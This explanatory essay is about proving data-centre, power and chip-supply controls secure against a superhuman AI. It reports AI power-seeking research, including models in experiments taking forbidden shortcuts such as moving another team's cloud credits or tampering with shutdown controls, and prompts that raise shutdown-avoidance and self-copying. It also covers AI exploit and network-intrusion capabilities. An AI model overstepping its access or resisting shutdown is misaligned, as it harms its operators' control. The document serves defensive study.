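# Provably secure defences for power, chip manufacturing and computing infrastructure against a superhuman AI

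## What is to be defended, from whom, and what a security proof is

Advanced AI systems run on accelerators, which are chips, such as graphics processors (GPUs), built for the calculations that AI models need. Companies install thousands of them in data centres, which draw electricity through substations and depend on specialised factories for new chips. Whoever controls this chain decides which AI systems run, on what scale, and when they stop. Could people build it so that an AI far more capable than they are could not take it over?

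Ordinary security engineering tries to make a takeover difficult. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes a more demanding approach for AI, which is to prove mathematically that certain takeovers cannot happen. Such a proof needs an exact description of the system, the attacker and the event to rule out, whether the system is a national grid or a single site. The example used throughout is a fictional data centre with 10,000 accelerators, one substation and one chip supplier.

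### Why an AI might seek computing power

The classic argument comes from *The Basic AI Drives*, by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007). In *AGI-08 Talk*, given at a conference in March 2008, Omohundro (2009) used a chess-playing robot as his example. He defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. A robot whose only goal is to win at chess can't win once somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. More space, time, matter and energy help with almost any goal, and the goal of winning at chess gives the robot no reason not to take them from somebody else. Omohundro concluded that the robot would resist shutdown, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Philosophers now discuss the idea as instrumental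 convergence, the claim that very different final goals make the same intermediate goals useful.

The main reply is that an agent need not pursue every resource that would be useful for its goals. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) grants that money would help with many of his own goals, but says he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because agents have several goals at once and he also cares about other people and fairness. An argument for catastrophe therefore has to show that AI systems would pursue power, not just that power is useful, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad finds neither step established. He argues that what an agent does with a useful resource depends on its architecture, its capacity for learning values and its training environment.

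Thorstad makes the same objection to the mathematical versions of the argument. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that keeping options open is the better policy under most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes. Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one final state, or carry on and choose between two others. There are six ways to assign the values 1, 2 and 3 to these states. In four of them, the state worth 3 is one the agent can reach only by carrying on, so an agent with randomly assigned values carries on two-thirds of the time. Thorstad accepts the count but doubts that it predicts much, since nobody assigns an AI's values at random, just as a person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her doesn't have that preference by luck.

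Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a middle position. He models an agent with unknown goals moving through a tree of choices, and measures its power by the range of prospects it can still bring about. An agent with random goals does tend to choose more power in this sense, but many pairs of positions cannot be ranked. An agent content with almost anything will want the power to avert a few bad outcomes, while one satisfied by almost nothing will want the power to make a few good outcomes likelier, so an observer who does not know which of the two is choosing cannot predict the choice. Absolute or near-absolute power is the exception, because nearly every such agent would rank it at the top. This exception matters for infrastructure defence because the attacker under consideration might have a real chance of gaining that much power.

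Experiments on existing models support the part of Thorstad's reply that concerns differences between systems. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models realistic computing jobs, each with an approved procedure and a tempting shortcut that the rules usually forbade. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took it, while Gemini 3 Flash did in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%. When the approved procedure was blocked, so that only the shortcut could finish the job, the number of runs using the shortcut rose from 4 in 210 to 37 in 210. The researchers found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users, and they caution that such behaviour does not by itself confirm the instrumental convergence thesis.

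This tendency is also easy to change by prompting. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) tested Qwen3 models on 76 scenarios that invite behaviour such as avoiding shutdown or self-copying. One instruction-trained model proposed or endorsed such behaviour in 81.69% of its answers when a short addition to the prompt encouraged it, and in 2.82% when the addition forbade it. The same model without instruction training shifted much less, from 60.00% to 25.35%. This only partly helps a defender, because whoever writes the prompt can increase the behaviour as well as reduce it.

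Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, rejects the argument as a proof of disaster. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that models are not single-minded maximisers, and that training can shape how they go about a task as well as what they aim at. He accepts a more moderate version, in which models behave in strange and unpredictable ways, some of that behaviour will be coherent and persistent, and some of it will be destructive. That version is enough to justify defending infrastructure, which is worthwhile even if only a few highly capable AIs might attack it, on their own initiative or on somebody's instructions.

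### Routes to computing power

The machines closest to an AI are the ones it already runs on. It could run jobs that nobody ordered, use more of the accelerators than its operators allotted, or keep running after they tried to stop it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues include small versions of these behaviours in their tasks. In one, the agent has to submit a training job before a deadline and can reach someone else's GPU account, which has higher privileges. In another, it must finish an analysis on a virtual machine that is about to be shut down, and tampering with the shutdown controls is a shortcut.

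An AI could also enter other people's machines through a software flaw or with a stolen password. Omohundro's chess robot does this when it copies itself elsewhere.

An AI could get computing power without a break-in by paying for it. Cloud companies rent out accelerators to customers with an account and money, and an AI could earn the money, steal it, or spend someone else's budget. Another of the benchmark's tasks tests the last of these. The approved route was blocked and a cloud budget was 500 credits short. The model GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits over from another team and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. Access controls may all work as designed when an AI pays for computing power, so a defence has to track who is using how much of it and for what.

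The remaining route is through the people who operate the machines, the power supply and the factories. The powerful AI that Amodei describes has no body, but it has every interface that a remote worker has, so it could order materials, give people instructions and operate equipment through a computer. A technician who acts on a convincing message could let it in even if the software has no flaws. Whoever controls a substation decides whether the accelerators it supplies can run, and someone who can alter a chip design before manufacture may never need to attack the finished machine. Tegmark and Omohundro accordingly list GPUs, the factories that make them and those factories' supply chains as the next things to secure after nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories.

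### What a security proof establishes

"Secure" can mean several things. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, offer three definitions: a system may withstand the attacks that people actually carry out over some period, or all possible attacks, or all attacks feasible for an attacker with specified powers of computation and observation. A security proof concerns the last. It is a chain of logical deduction about a mathematical model of the system, and its conclusion has this form:

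*For every attacker A in the class C, the model M, with A acting on it, keeps the property P.*

People have to write down C, M and P before they can prove anything. The class C comes from the attacker model, which sets out what the attacker can reach, send, see and compute. M describes how the system behaves. P comes from the specification, which defines exactly, in a formal language, what the system must always or never do. *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) puts the same idea in terms of failure: an adversary with specified capabilities cannot push the system into a specified unsafe state. Its suggested trial project is a mechanical lock that provably nobody can pick.

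An electronic lock is an easier example to start with. Suppose a small controller operates the lock on a machine room door. It is in one of three states: LOCKED, READY (the bolt is back but the door is still shut) or OPEN. It receives three signals. "Badge" means that the card reader has accepted a staff badge, "handle" means that somebody has turned the handle, and "relock" means that the door has stayed shut for five seconds. The controller starts in LOCKED, and the table gives its next state for each combination of state and signal.

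| Current state | badge | handle | relock |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOCKED | READY | LOCKED | LOCKED |
| READY | READY | OPEN | LOCKED |
| OPEN | OPEN | OPEN | LOCKED |

In the attacker model, an attacker can turn the handle and work the door as often as it likes, in any order and at any speed, but cannot make the reader send the badge signal. The specification's only rule is that the controller never reaches OPEN unless a member of staff has presented a badge since the controller was last in LOCKED.

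The proof establishes a slightly stronger statement, that whenever the controller is in READY *or* OPEN, a member of staff has presented a badge since the last LOCKED. The controller starts in LOCKED, where there is nothing to check. From LOCKED, the handle and relock signals change nothing. The badge signal leads to READY, but only staff can cause it, so the statement still holds. From READY or OPEN, the badge and handle signals keep the controller out of LOCKED, so the earlier badge still counts. The relock signal returns it to LOCKED, where there is nothing to check. These cases cover all nine cells and none makes the statement false, so it holds after a sequence of signals of any length.

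This argument does not depend on how clever the attacker is. A burglar at the door can use only the actions in the handle and relock columns, and the same is true of a superhuman AI that fits the attacker model. This is why proof is attractive against an opponent whose ideas nobody can anticipate.

### From the lock to real systems

Formal verification applies this kind of reasoning to real software and hardware, with a machine checking the steps because there are soon too many cases to work through on paper. Engineers usually work in a proof assistant, a program that takes the ideas of a proof from a person, fills in routine steps and rejects invalid ones. Klein, Andronick and colleagues used one called Isabelle/HOL in *seL4* to verify the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of the programming language C. A program called a proof checker makes the final decision to accept or reject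 a finished proof, regardless of who or what wrote it. A checker can be very small. The one for Metamath, a formal language that can express mainstream mathematics, takes 300 lines of Python.

The trusted base is everything that the proof does not cover but that must work correctly for the proof to mean anything. For the lock, it includes the card reader (which must accept only genuine badges), the motor that moves the bolt, the chip that is supposed to follow the table, and the checker. For their operating-system core, seL4, Klein and colleagues assumed that the hardware, the start-up code, some hand-written low-level code and the compiler (the program that translates C into machine instructions) were correct. *What the Proofs Assume*, published by the seL4 project, includes the condition that engineers must separately verify the driver software for any device that can write to memory without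 going through the processor. With the proof, some 7,500 lines of C no longer had to be searched for ways an attacker might get in, which left the assumptions and the specification to examine.

Testing, unlike proof, checks a program only on the inputs someone tries. Klein and colleagues give the example of one line of code that divides the smaller of two whole numbers by the larger. Tests on 4 and 2, and then on 8 and 16, execute every part of the line without trouble, but on 0 and −1 it divides by zero. That input is easy to find in a one-line program, but nobody can be sure of having found every input that makes a large program fail.

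A tester who sees the lock only from outside has the same problem. There are about 3.5 billion sequences of twenty signals, and the fault may need a longer one. If the programmer had added a counter of handle turns that runs from 0 to 255 and then returns to 0, and the door opened by mistake when the counter returned to 0, no test with fewer than 256 turns would reveal the fault. A proof would have to include the counter in its model, which would then have 768 states instead of three, and the check would fail at the step from 255 to 0. A tester who knew for certain that the controller had only three states could try all nine cells of the table, which would amount to a proof.

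### What "human-designed" means

In a human-designed defence, people choose the architecture (which components exist, which of them connect and which can overrule the others). They also write the specification and decide which proof checker to trust, keeping it small enough to understand. Machines may do the rest, including writing the code and the proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal divides the work in a similar way, where people are responsible for the specification, with AI helping to spot omissions, and AI writes the code and proves that it meets the specification.

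The arrangement works because finding a proof can be much harder than checking one. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, so the search can be too large for any human team, while the Metamath checker's running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof it checks. Suppose the owner of the machine room asks an untrusted AI for a faster controller, and the AI returns a table with fifty states and a long proof that it obeys the badge rule. If the AI has hidden a path that opens the door without a badge, no valid proof of the rule exists for that table, so the checker will reject whatever proof the AI supplied. If the checker accepts the proof, the new table obeys the rule, whatever the AI was trying to do.

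The AI must not be able to change the specification or the checker. If it deleted the words "since it was last in LOCKED" from the specification, a controller that lets everyone in forever after the first badge of the day would pass with a valid proof.

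## Judging the attacker: why ordinary security is not enough

Proofs take a lot of work, and most organisations manage without them. They install updates, limit who can log in to what, watch their networks for intruders and repair the damage when one gets in. Whether the example site could rely on the same methods depends on how skilled its attacker is.

### The defender's disadvantage

Suppose the site has 1,000 components through which an attacker could get in, from login pages and network switches to the software in a cooling pump. Each has a 99.9% chance of withstanding attack, independently of the rest. The chance that they all do is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The attacker needs only one to fail, so it has about a 63% chance of getting in. To give the whole site a 99% chance of holding, the operator would have to cut each component's chance of failing from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000.

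Real components are not independent. The 10,000 accelerators probably run the same firmware (the software built into a device), so they are likely to either all resist an attack or all fail. In this calculation they count as closer to one component than to 10,000. That makes a break-in less likely but much worse, since a single flaw would let the attacker into all of them.

The 99.9% figure is also less reliable than it looks, because an operator can estimate it only from past attacks, and the results of those attacks depended on the attackers' skill. A flaw that no human attacker noticed doesn't affect the estimate, but a better attacker could still find it.

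Designers' confidence in their own work is no better evidence. In 1998 the cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote that anyone, from a clueless amateur to the best in the field, can create an algorithm that he himself can't break. The writer Cory Doctorow later named this Schneier's law, though Charles Babbage had made much the same complaint about inventors of ciphers in 1864. Schneier explains in *Schneier's Law* that the mistake is to treat one's own failure to break a system as evidence that nobody can. He thought the only real test was years of analysis by the best cryptographers.

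That test works if the analysts are about as good as the eventual attackers. If the attacker is cleverer than every analyst, a clean result shows only that the site would survive an attack by the analysts. The operator could ask another highly capable AI to look for flaws, but would then have to trust it to report what it found. A proof avoids this problem, but Schneier's law still applies to the proof's attacker model, because people can leave out attacks they cannot think of.

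### What AI attackers could do by December 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model with unusual ability in computer security. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that the model found in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video. FFmpeg divides each frame into numbered slices and keeps a table of which slice each block of the picture belongs to. The table uses the number 65,535 for blocks not yet assigned to a slice, but FFmpeg did not stop the slice counter from reaching that number. Ordinary video has only a handful of slices per frame, but an attacker could build a frame with 65,536. FFmpeg would then treat a nonexistent block as real and write data outside its allotted memory.

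This flaw resembles the one in the door lock, whose hidden counter of handle turns let people in on the 256th turn. It had been open to attack since 2010, and every human reviewer and automated test had missed it. Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily turn it into a working attack. They also report a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. That flaw would let a remote attacker crash machines at will. The search that found it took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000 in total.

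An attacker who finds a flaw still needs an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do something. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits for 50 known flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, with five attempts at each. It produced working exploits 181 times, whereas its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced two in several hundred attempts. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* points out that each attempt started from a crash somebody had already found, and that the test left out Firefox's sandbox, the barrier that confines a web page's code. The 181 successes are therefore not 181 ways into a real browser. In a separate case, however, Mythos Preview combined four flaws into one exploit that escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

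Data centres use a kind of sandbox too. They run different customers' jobs on the same hardware, and a program called a virtual machine monitor keeps the jobs apart. Mythos Preview found a flaw in one such program, already in commercial use, that let a customer's job write into the host machine's memory. The program was written in a language designed to prevent such errors, but these languages still allow exceptions for code that deals directly with hardware. The model did not manage to turn the flaw into a working exploit.

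Later models were better at attacking whole networks. On 1 December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, a simulation of a research company's network that took it five months to build. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, helped review the design. Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted way in. Each model started with a connection to the network but no account on it. It had to take control of the research division's Windows machines by recovering an administrator's password in its stored, scrambled form. AISI gave it that goal and no further guidance. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. The table adds run counts from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s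 hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Successes | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Several conditions helped the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, as Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The network ran automated protection software, but no person or AI responded to intrusions. One Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A misconfigured router also let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network, so they could skip the outer machines they were supposed to break into first.

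The absence of responders is the most important of these conditions for the example site, because a median attack of 15 hours leaves time for an alert team to notice and cut the connection. The disabled safeguards are less reassuring, because an operator cannot count on every attacker's model having safeguards. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had cyber abilities 6 to 10 months behind the best models in 2025. AISI has since measured a smaller gap, but cautions that this does not predict whether open-weight models will match the jump made by Mythos Preview.

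An earlier AISI simulation, Cooling Tower, more closely resembles the site's substation. It simulates an industrial control system, the computers, sensors and switches that run physical equipment. A later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

AI models still fail against some targets, but they are improving quickly. The security company Irregular tests models against real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of security tasks leading models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take human experts, had been doubling every 4.7 months (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability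 is speeding past earlier projections*). Martin (2026) reported in September, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that AI agents have also left their test environments and broken into other systems.

None of these models is superhuman in the sense that matters here, but infrastructure operators do not reliably stop even human attackers. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes what happened when the US cybersecurity agency CISA sent its own teams to attack two critical infrastructure organisations. The teams gained extensive control of both networks, and only one organisation detected and contained the first intrusion.

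### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 partner organisations access to Mythos Preview and also ran the model over more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May 2026 the model had found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in these projects. The projects' maintainers had received 1,596 reports and made 97 fixes.

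Comparing 23,019 with 97 overstates the problem in some ways. Outside firms had reviewed only 1,900 of the candidates. They confirmed 1,726, but Anthropic probably did not send them a random selection, so the rest may be less reliable. Only one of eight published flaws that the model rated critical kept that rating after review. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) also notes that many maintainers were still early in the 90 days they usually get before a flaw becomes public.

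Even so, there are too few people to confirm and fix flaws. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. An attacker can try a suspected flaw without waiting for anyone to confirm it. Even after a project fixes its code, the example site is not protected until its operator installs the fix.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) writes that there is "something fishy about the data". He finds it strange that almost none of the flaws had been fixed, and he objects that Anthropic will not release the details. He also rejects the common belief that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws.

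Later numbers partly support his unease about the data. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) of the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public records about five months after the project began. He found 26,153 reported flaws, with 421 fixes on Anthropic's dashboard but only 202 in its detailed ledger. On either count, fewer than 2% of the findings had led to a recorded fix. Both totals imply a backlog, though its exact size is uncertain.

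### Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal

A proof would take whatever it covers out of this race. Tegmark and Omohundro use the term *provably compliant system* for any hardware, software, social arrangement or mixture of these that provably meets a formal specification. Their 2023 proposal includes two other ideas about how such a system would work in practice.

*Proof-carrying code* is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it will follow certain rules when run. George Necula proposed it in a 1998 thesis. Its early uses were modest, such as showing that a program never confuses one type of data with another. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to extend it by finding proofs too complex for people. A *provable contract* is secure hardware that checks for compliance before it allows an action. The check may involve a proof, a cryptographic signature or both.

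At the example site, a customer might submit a training job with a proof that the job never sends data outside its assigned machines. A checker built into the accelerators would check each step of the proof, and the chips would run the job only if every step was valid. The operating system could record which programs had passed, so that each would need to be checked only once. In the substation, a similar contract could stop a switch from cutting the power unless the command carried the required authorisations. The same kind of hardware could also require a licence or a steady supply of digital tokens to keep computing.

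Tegmark and Omohundro also want contracts to replace some human discretion. They expect a capable AI to persuade, bribe or blackmail people, so a small group with the power to override everything would be an obvious target. Because somebody must still be able to change the rules, they propose *meta-contracts*, which might specify a voting procedure for amending a contract. If an intruder opens the hardware, its sensors should detect this and erase the cryptographic keys inside. They acknowledge that an attacker could deliberately trigger this mechanism to disable the equipment.

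The most controversial part concerns neural networks, the type of program behind today's leading AI systems. Tegmark and Omohundro consider them too messy to verify easily, so they expect AI to learn with neural networks and then translate what it has learned into ordinary code with proofs. Defending a site doesn't require verifying or translating the neural network. For example, a rule that a job never writes outside its own memory applies to the system around the job, so a proof of it can hold no matter what the neural network inside the job computes.

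### Does a missing proof mean a way in?

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is probably the only approach that can keep people safe from a hostile superhuman AI. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, a result in logic that any statement true in every situation fitting a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. From this and the fact that computers have a finite number of states, they conclude that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI may well find.

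The core of this is correct for a fully described finite system, and it does not need Gödel. Start from the system's first state, list every state that the attacker's possible actions can lead to, and repeat until no new ones appear. If the list includes a forbidden state, the steps that led there are an attack; otherwise, the completed list is a proof that the system is secure. For the three-state door lock the list is a proof, and for the version with the hidden counter it contains an attack. Every finite system that is secure in its model therefore has a proof of this, so a design with no such proof cannot turn out to be safe.

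But a defender can observe only that nobody has found a proof, not that none exists. One kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits, and no computer could list them all. Engineers therefore look for a shorter argument, like the statement about badges that settled the lock example. If they fail, the system may have a flaw, or it may be secure for reasons nobody has worked out. The description may also be incomplete. If the engineers never specify what happens when the badge and handle signals arrive at the same time, they cannot prove the badge rule, even if the door's controller deals with that case safely.

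A violation can also exist but be useless to the attacker. Suppose the lock opened to a secret key of 128 binary digits. The rule "nobody without the key ever opens the door" is false, because somebody could guess the key. But there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and trying them all at a trillion guesses a second would take about ten billion billion years. Under the strict version of the completeness argument, this lock is insecure, as is almost every system that relies on a password or key. A more useful property would limit the attacker's chance of success within a given number of guesses. Defenders usually need limits of this kind, and Tegmark and Omohundro themselves call for methods of proving them. A more intelligent attacker may still find a shortcut that makes guessing unnecessary.

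The most serious gap is between the model and the world. If a strong magnet can pull back the bolt, the door opens while the controller stays in LOCKED, and the proof about the controller is still valid. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel raised a broader form of this worry in a passage quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), where he doubts that a proof of an AI's own safety would stay relevant after the next revision of physics. Modelling a lock takes far less physics than modelling a mind, but the lock's designers still have to decide which physical effects to include. Tegmark and Omohundro list this as an unsolved problem. Engineers would have to limit the error in treating a physical device as a computation, and ideally prove that sensors detect every physically possible attack.

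The completeness argument is therefore a good reason to distrust a critical component if every attempt to prove it secure has failed. It does not show that every unproved component has a flaw that an attacker has the resources to exploit, or that a proved component is safe outside the model used in the proof.

### The case for layers, patches and AI defenders

Carlini and colleagues are more optimistic about ordinary security. They expect language models to help attackers more for a while but defenders more in the long run, as happened with fuzzers, which are tools that feed a program huge numbers of random inputs and check for crashes. People feared that fuzzers would mainly help attackers. Fuzzers did help attackers, but they are now a standard way for projects to find their own flaws. Developers could likewise run a model over all new code before releasing it.

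Some organisations already fix flaws very quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that by November 2026 the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The backlog in volunteer-run projects may therefore be due more to staffing than to the limits of AI-assisted repair.

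Layers also reverse the arithmetic of the 1,000 components, because an attacker has to get through every layer. If three independent barriers each stop 90% of attempts, only one attempt in a thousand succeeds. Attacks outside the laboratory support this approach so far. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that none of the weaknesses involved were new. Established good practice therefore still helps against attackers of this kind.

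Automating the defence is harder than automating the attack. Dave Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, argues that an attacking AI gets a clear signal when an exploit works, while a defending AI often has no such measure of success. Mistakes also do the defender more harm. An attacker may lose almost nothing when an attack fails, but a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the business it was meant to protect, so a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. Chismon thinks organisations cannot yet rely on AI agents to defend them. His agency is working on the problem, and AI may well get better at defence, but an operator who hands over a site's defence to AI must trust it with many of the powers an attacker would want.

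The one-in-a-thousand figure for layers assumes independence, as the 37% did. A capable attacker looks for whatever the layers have in common, such as an administrator's account that works on all of them or a router that lets outside traffic pass as internal. Zero Energy had separate corporate, management and research zones, signed or encrypted internal traffic and a dedicated machine for administrators, and the two Astra models still reached their goal every time. A staffed response team might have stopped the models, but nobody has tested whether one would stop a much more capable attacker, and Schneier's law makes that difficult to test.

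Layered defence also depends on recovery. If ordinary criminals take over a company's server, the company can disconnect it, restore a backup and install the missing patch. That may be good enough for most of the example site's equipment. It is a poor plan for the controls over who can switch off the accelerators or change their firmware, because an attacker who captures those controls can prevent the repair.

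## Writing down the claim to be proved

The operator of the example site therefore wants a proof for the controls over who can run programs on the accelerators and who can stop them. Somebody first has to write down what those controls must achieve. People have to get this right themselves, because a proof checker will not catch a mistake in the claim being proved.

### Asset, outcome, access and time

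The writers start with the asset they want to protect, which at the site is the accelerators' computing time. Customers' data and the operator's money matter too, but each would need its own claim.

They then define the forbidden outcome as an event that somebody could detect. "An AI takes over the site" is too vague, because two engineers reading the same logs could disagree about whether it had happened. "An accelerator is running a program that nobody authorised" is better, because they could check this by comparing a list of running programs with a list of authorisations.

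The next part of the claim is the attacker's access. At the site, the attacker can send any messages, in any order, to any network connection. It has read the design documents and the source code. It can rent accelerators as an ordinary customer and run its own programs on them, and it may already control the office computers.

The claim also needs to specify the period it covers, and a shorter period leaves less to prove. The site's claim covers the time from the day the operator puts the site into service until somebody changes the hardware or the checking software. Engineers then have to repeat the proof for the new version. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, suggest giving an AI system a fixed period of operation, after which it shuts down unless its operators have verified it again.

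### Limits that hold for any attacker

Nobody can check an assumption that the attacker does not know about the debugging port, or will not think of sending two messages in reverse order. Adding such an assumption could make the proof easier, but it is probably false for an AI more capable than the designers. It also assumes what the proof was supposed to establish, that the attacker will not find a way in.

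Physical limits and limits on access hold no matter what the attacker thinks of. A link that carries 10 gigabits per second delivers at most six trillion bits in ten minutes, whoever is sending. No message can turn a switch that has no connection to the network. Omohundro argues in a comment on Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that proofs about the software are enough if an adversary can attack only through the digital channels that the designers provided. If it can also attack physically, engineers need a model of the device and a proof that it resists a stated class of physical attacks, which he says goes beyond today's common practice.

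Two of the limits may not hold. The site's authorisations depend on digital signatures, and proofs about those usually assume that nobody has a fast method for solving some mathematical problem. A good enough mathematician might find one. The known laws of physics could also be incomplete. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are accurate under ordinary conditions, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. Ammann is more cautious and limits the approach to AIs that could not discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. That restricts how intelligent the attacker can be, so the approach would not cover a sufficiently superhuman one.

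### The site claim

In plain English, the operator wants to prove this:

*No program without a valid authorisation from two named parties runs on any accelerator for more than ten minutes, whatever messages reach the site.*

The two parties might be the operator's head of security and an outside inspector. Requiring both means that an attacker gains nothing by deceiving or robbing only one of them. The time limit works like the digital tokens in Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal. If the tokens expire quickly, whoever issues them can shut down every system that depends on them by issuing no more. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to breeding dangerous bacteria to need a rare chemical, so that any bacteria escaping the laboratory soon die.

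The English sentence is not exact enough to prove. Read literally, it allows an unauthorised AI to run for nine minutes, save its work and start again as a new program, on all 10,000 accelerators, for ever. A more careful version removes this loophole:

*If accelerator c is running program p at time t, then both named parties have signed an authorisation for p on c that is no more than ten minutes old at t.*

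Under this version, an unauthorised program cannot run, and an authorised one stops within ten minutes unless both parties renew its authorisation. An attacker cannot record an authorisation and reuse it a week later, because it will be too old. Proving this version also proves the English one.

The claim also has to define what counts as the program, p. An accelerator often runs a small general-purpose program that loads a neural network from a file. If p means only the small program, an attacker can replace the network and keep the authorisation, so p has to include the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

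### Seven smaller claims

No single kind of proof covers software, chips, wiring and staff, so the site claim has to be split into parts that different specialists can work on. In the table, a side channel is a physical effect of computing, such as timing, heat or radio emission, that reveals secrets. A hardware trojan is a malicious change made to a chip during design or manufacture.

| | Smaller claim | What could happen if it is false |
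|---|---|---|
| 1 | The checking software is correct. | A malformed message gets an unauthorised program accepted. |
| 2 | Nobody can forge an authorisation. | The attacker signs for its own programs. |
| 3 | The chip behaves as designed and keeps its keys. | The chip skips a check that the software ordered, or a side channel reveals a key. |
| 4 | Operators can always cut the power, and no message can make equipment harm itself. | An accelerator ignores an expired authorisation and nobody can stop it, or the attacker wrecks the switch that would have stopped it. |
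| 5 | The chips are the ones the engineers designed. | A hardware trojan turns the check off. |
| 6 | The controls cover every chip on site. | The attacker uses accelerators that nobody listed. |
| 7 | Nobody can subvert the signers or the updates. | The signers approve the attacker's program, or an update replaces the checking software. |

Each of these claims needs its own attacker model. An attacker can target the checking software with messages alone. An attacker who wants the chip's keys may also be able to measure the chip's timing or heat. Planting a trojan requires access to the supplier's factory, and an attacker who wants a signature may telephone the signer. The phrase "whatever messages reach the site" covers only some of these attacks, but the site claim depends on resisting all of them.

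Claim 4 is partly a backup. If the other six claims held perfectly, unauthorised programs would never run and nobody would need to cut the power. But a proof about a chip may rest on a mistaken model of the chip, and cutting the power stops an accelerator even if the model is wrong.

### A claim that is provable and useless

Suppose the writers had chosen a different sentence:

*No program that the checker has rejected ever runs on an accelerator.*

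The weaker claim that the site never starts a program the checker has rejected sounds similar but is far easier to prove. Engineers need only show that the scheduling software consults the list of rejected programs before it starts anything. But a checker that never rejects a program would satisfy this claim. So would a site where programs can start without going to the checker, since the checker has not rejected those either. An untrusted AI could supply either design along with a valid proof that it meets the claim.

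Engineers can catch such mistakes by sabotaging the design. If they delete the signature check and the proof still works, the statement does not depend on signatures and needs rewriting. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to criticise a draft specification and to generate cases in which two candidate versions give different answers, though people would still have to decide which answer they wanted.

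A data centre with no electricity would satisfy the real site claim, because the claim doesn't require authorised jobs to run. The operator also wants those jobs to run, but can't guarantee it against the same attacker, who may be able to flood the network so that renewals never arrive. In that case the accelerators stop, and the site claim allows this loss of availability by design.

### The dispute over models of the world

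Dalrymple and colleagues' approach, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* supplies a proof that the system meets the specification within the world model, or at least a bound on the probability that it fails. One of their examples is a computing centre that keeps unauthorised applications off its machines.

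They grade specifications from 0, for no specification, to 7, for a complete account of what humans might want in every context. The site claim fits their description of level 3, a hand-written rule for a limited property that is fairly easy to formalise. They list several such rules as early targets, including machines that nobody can log in to without valid credentials and AI hardware with a time limit or a remote kill switch.

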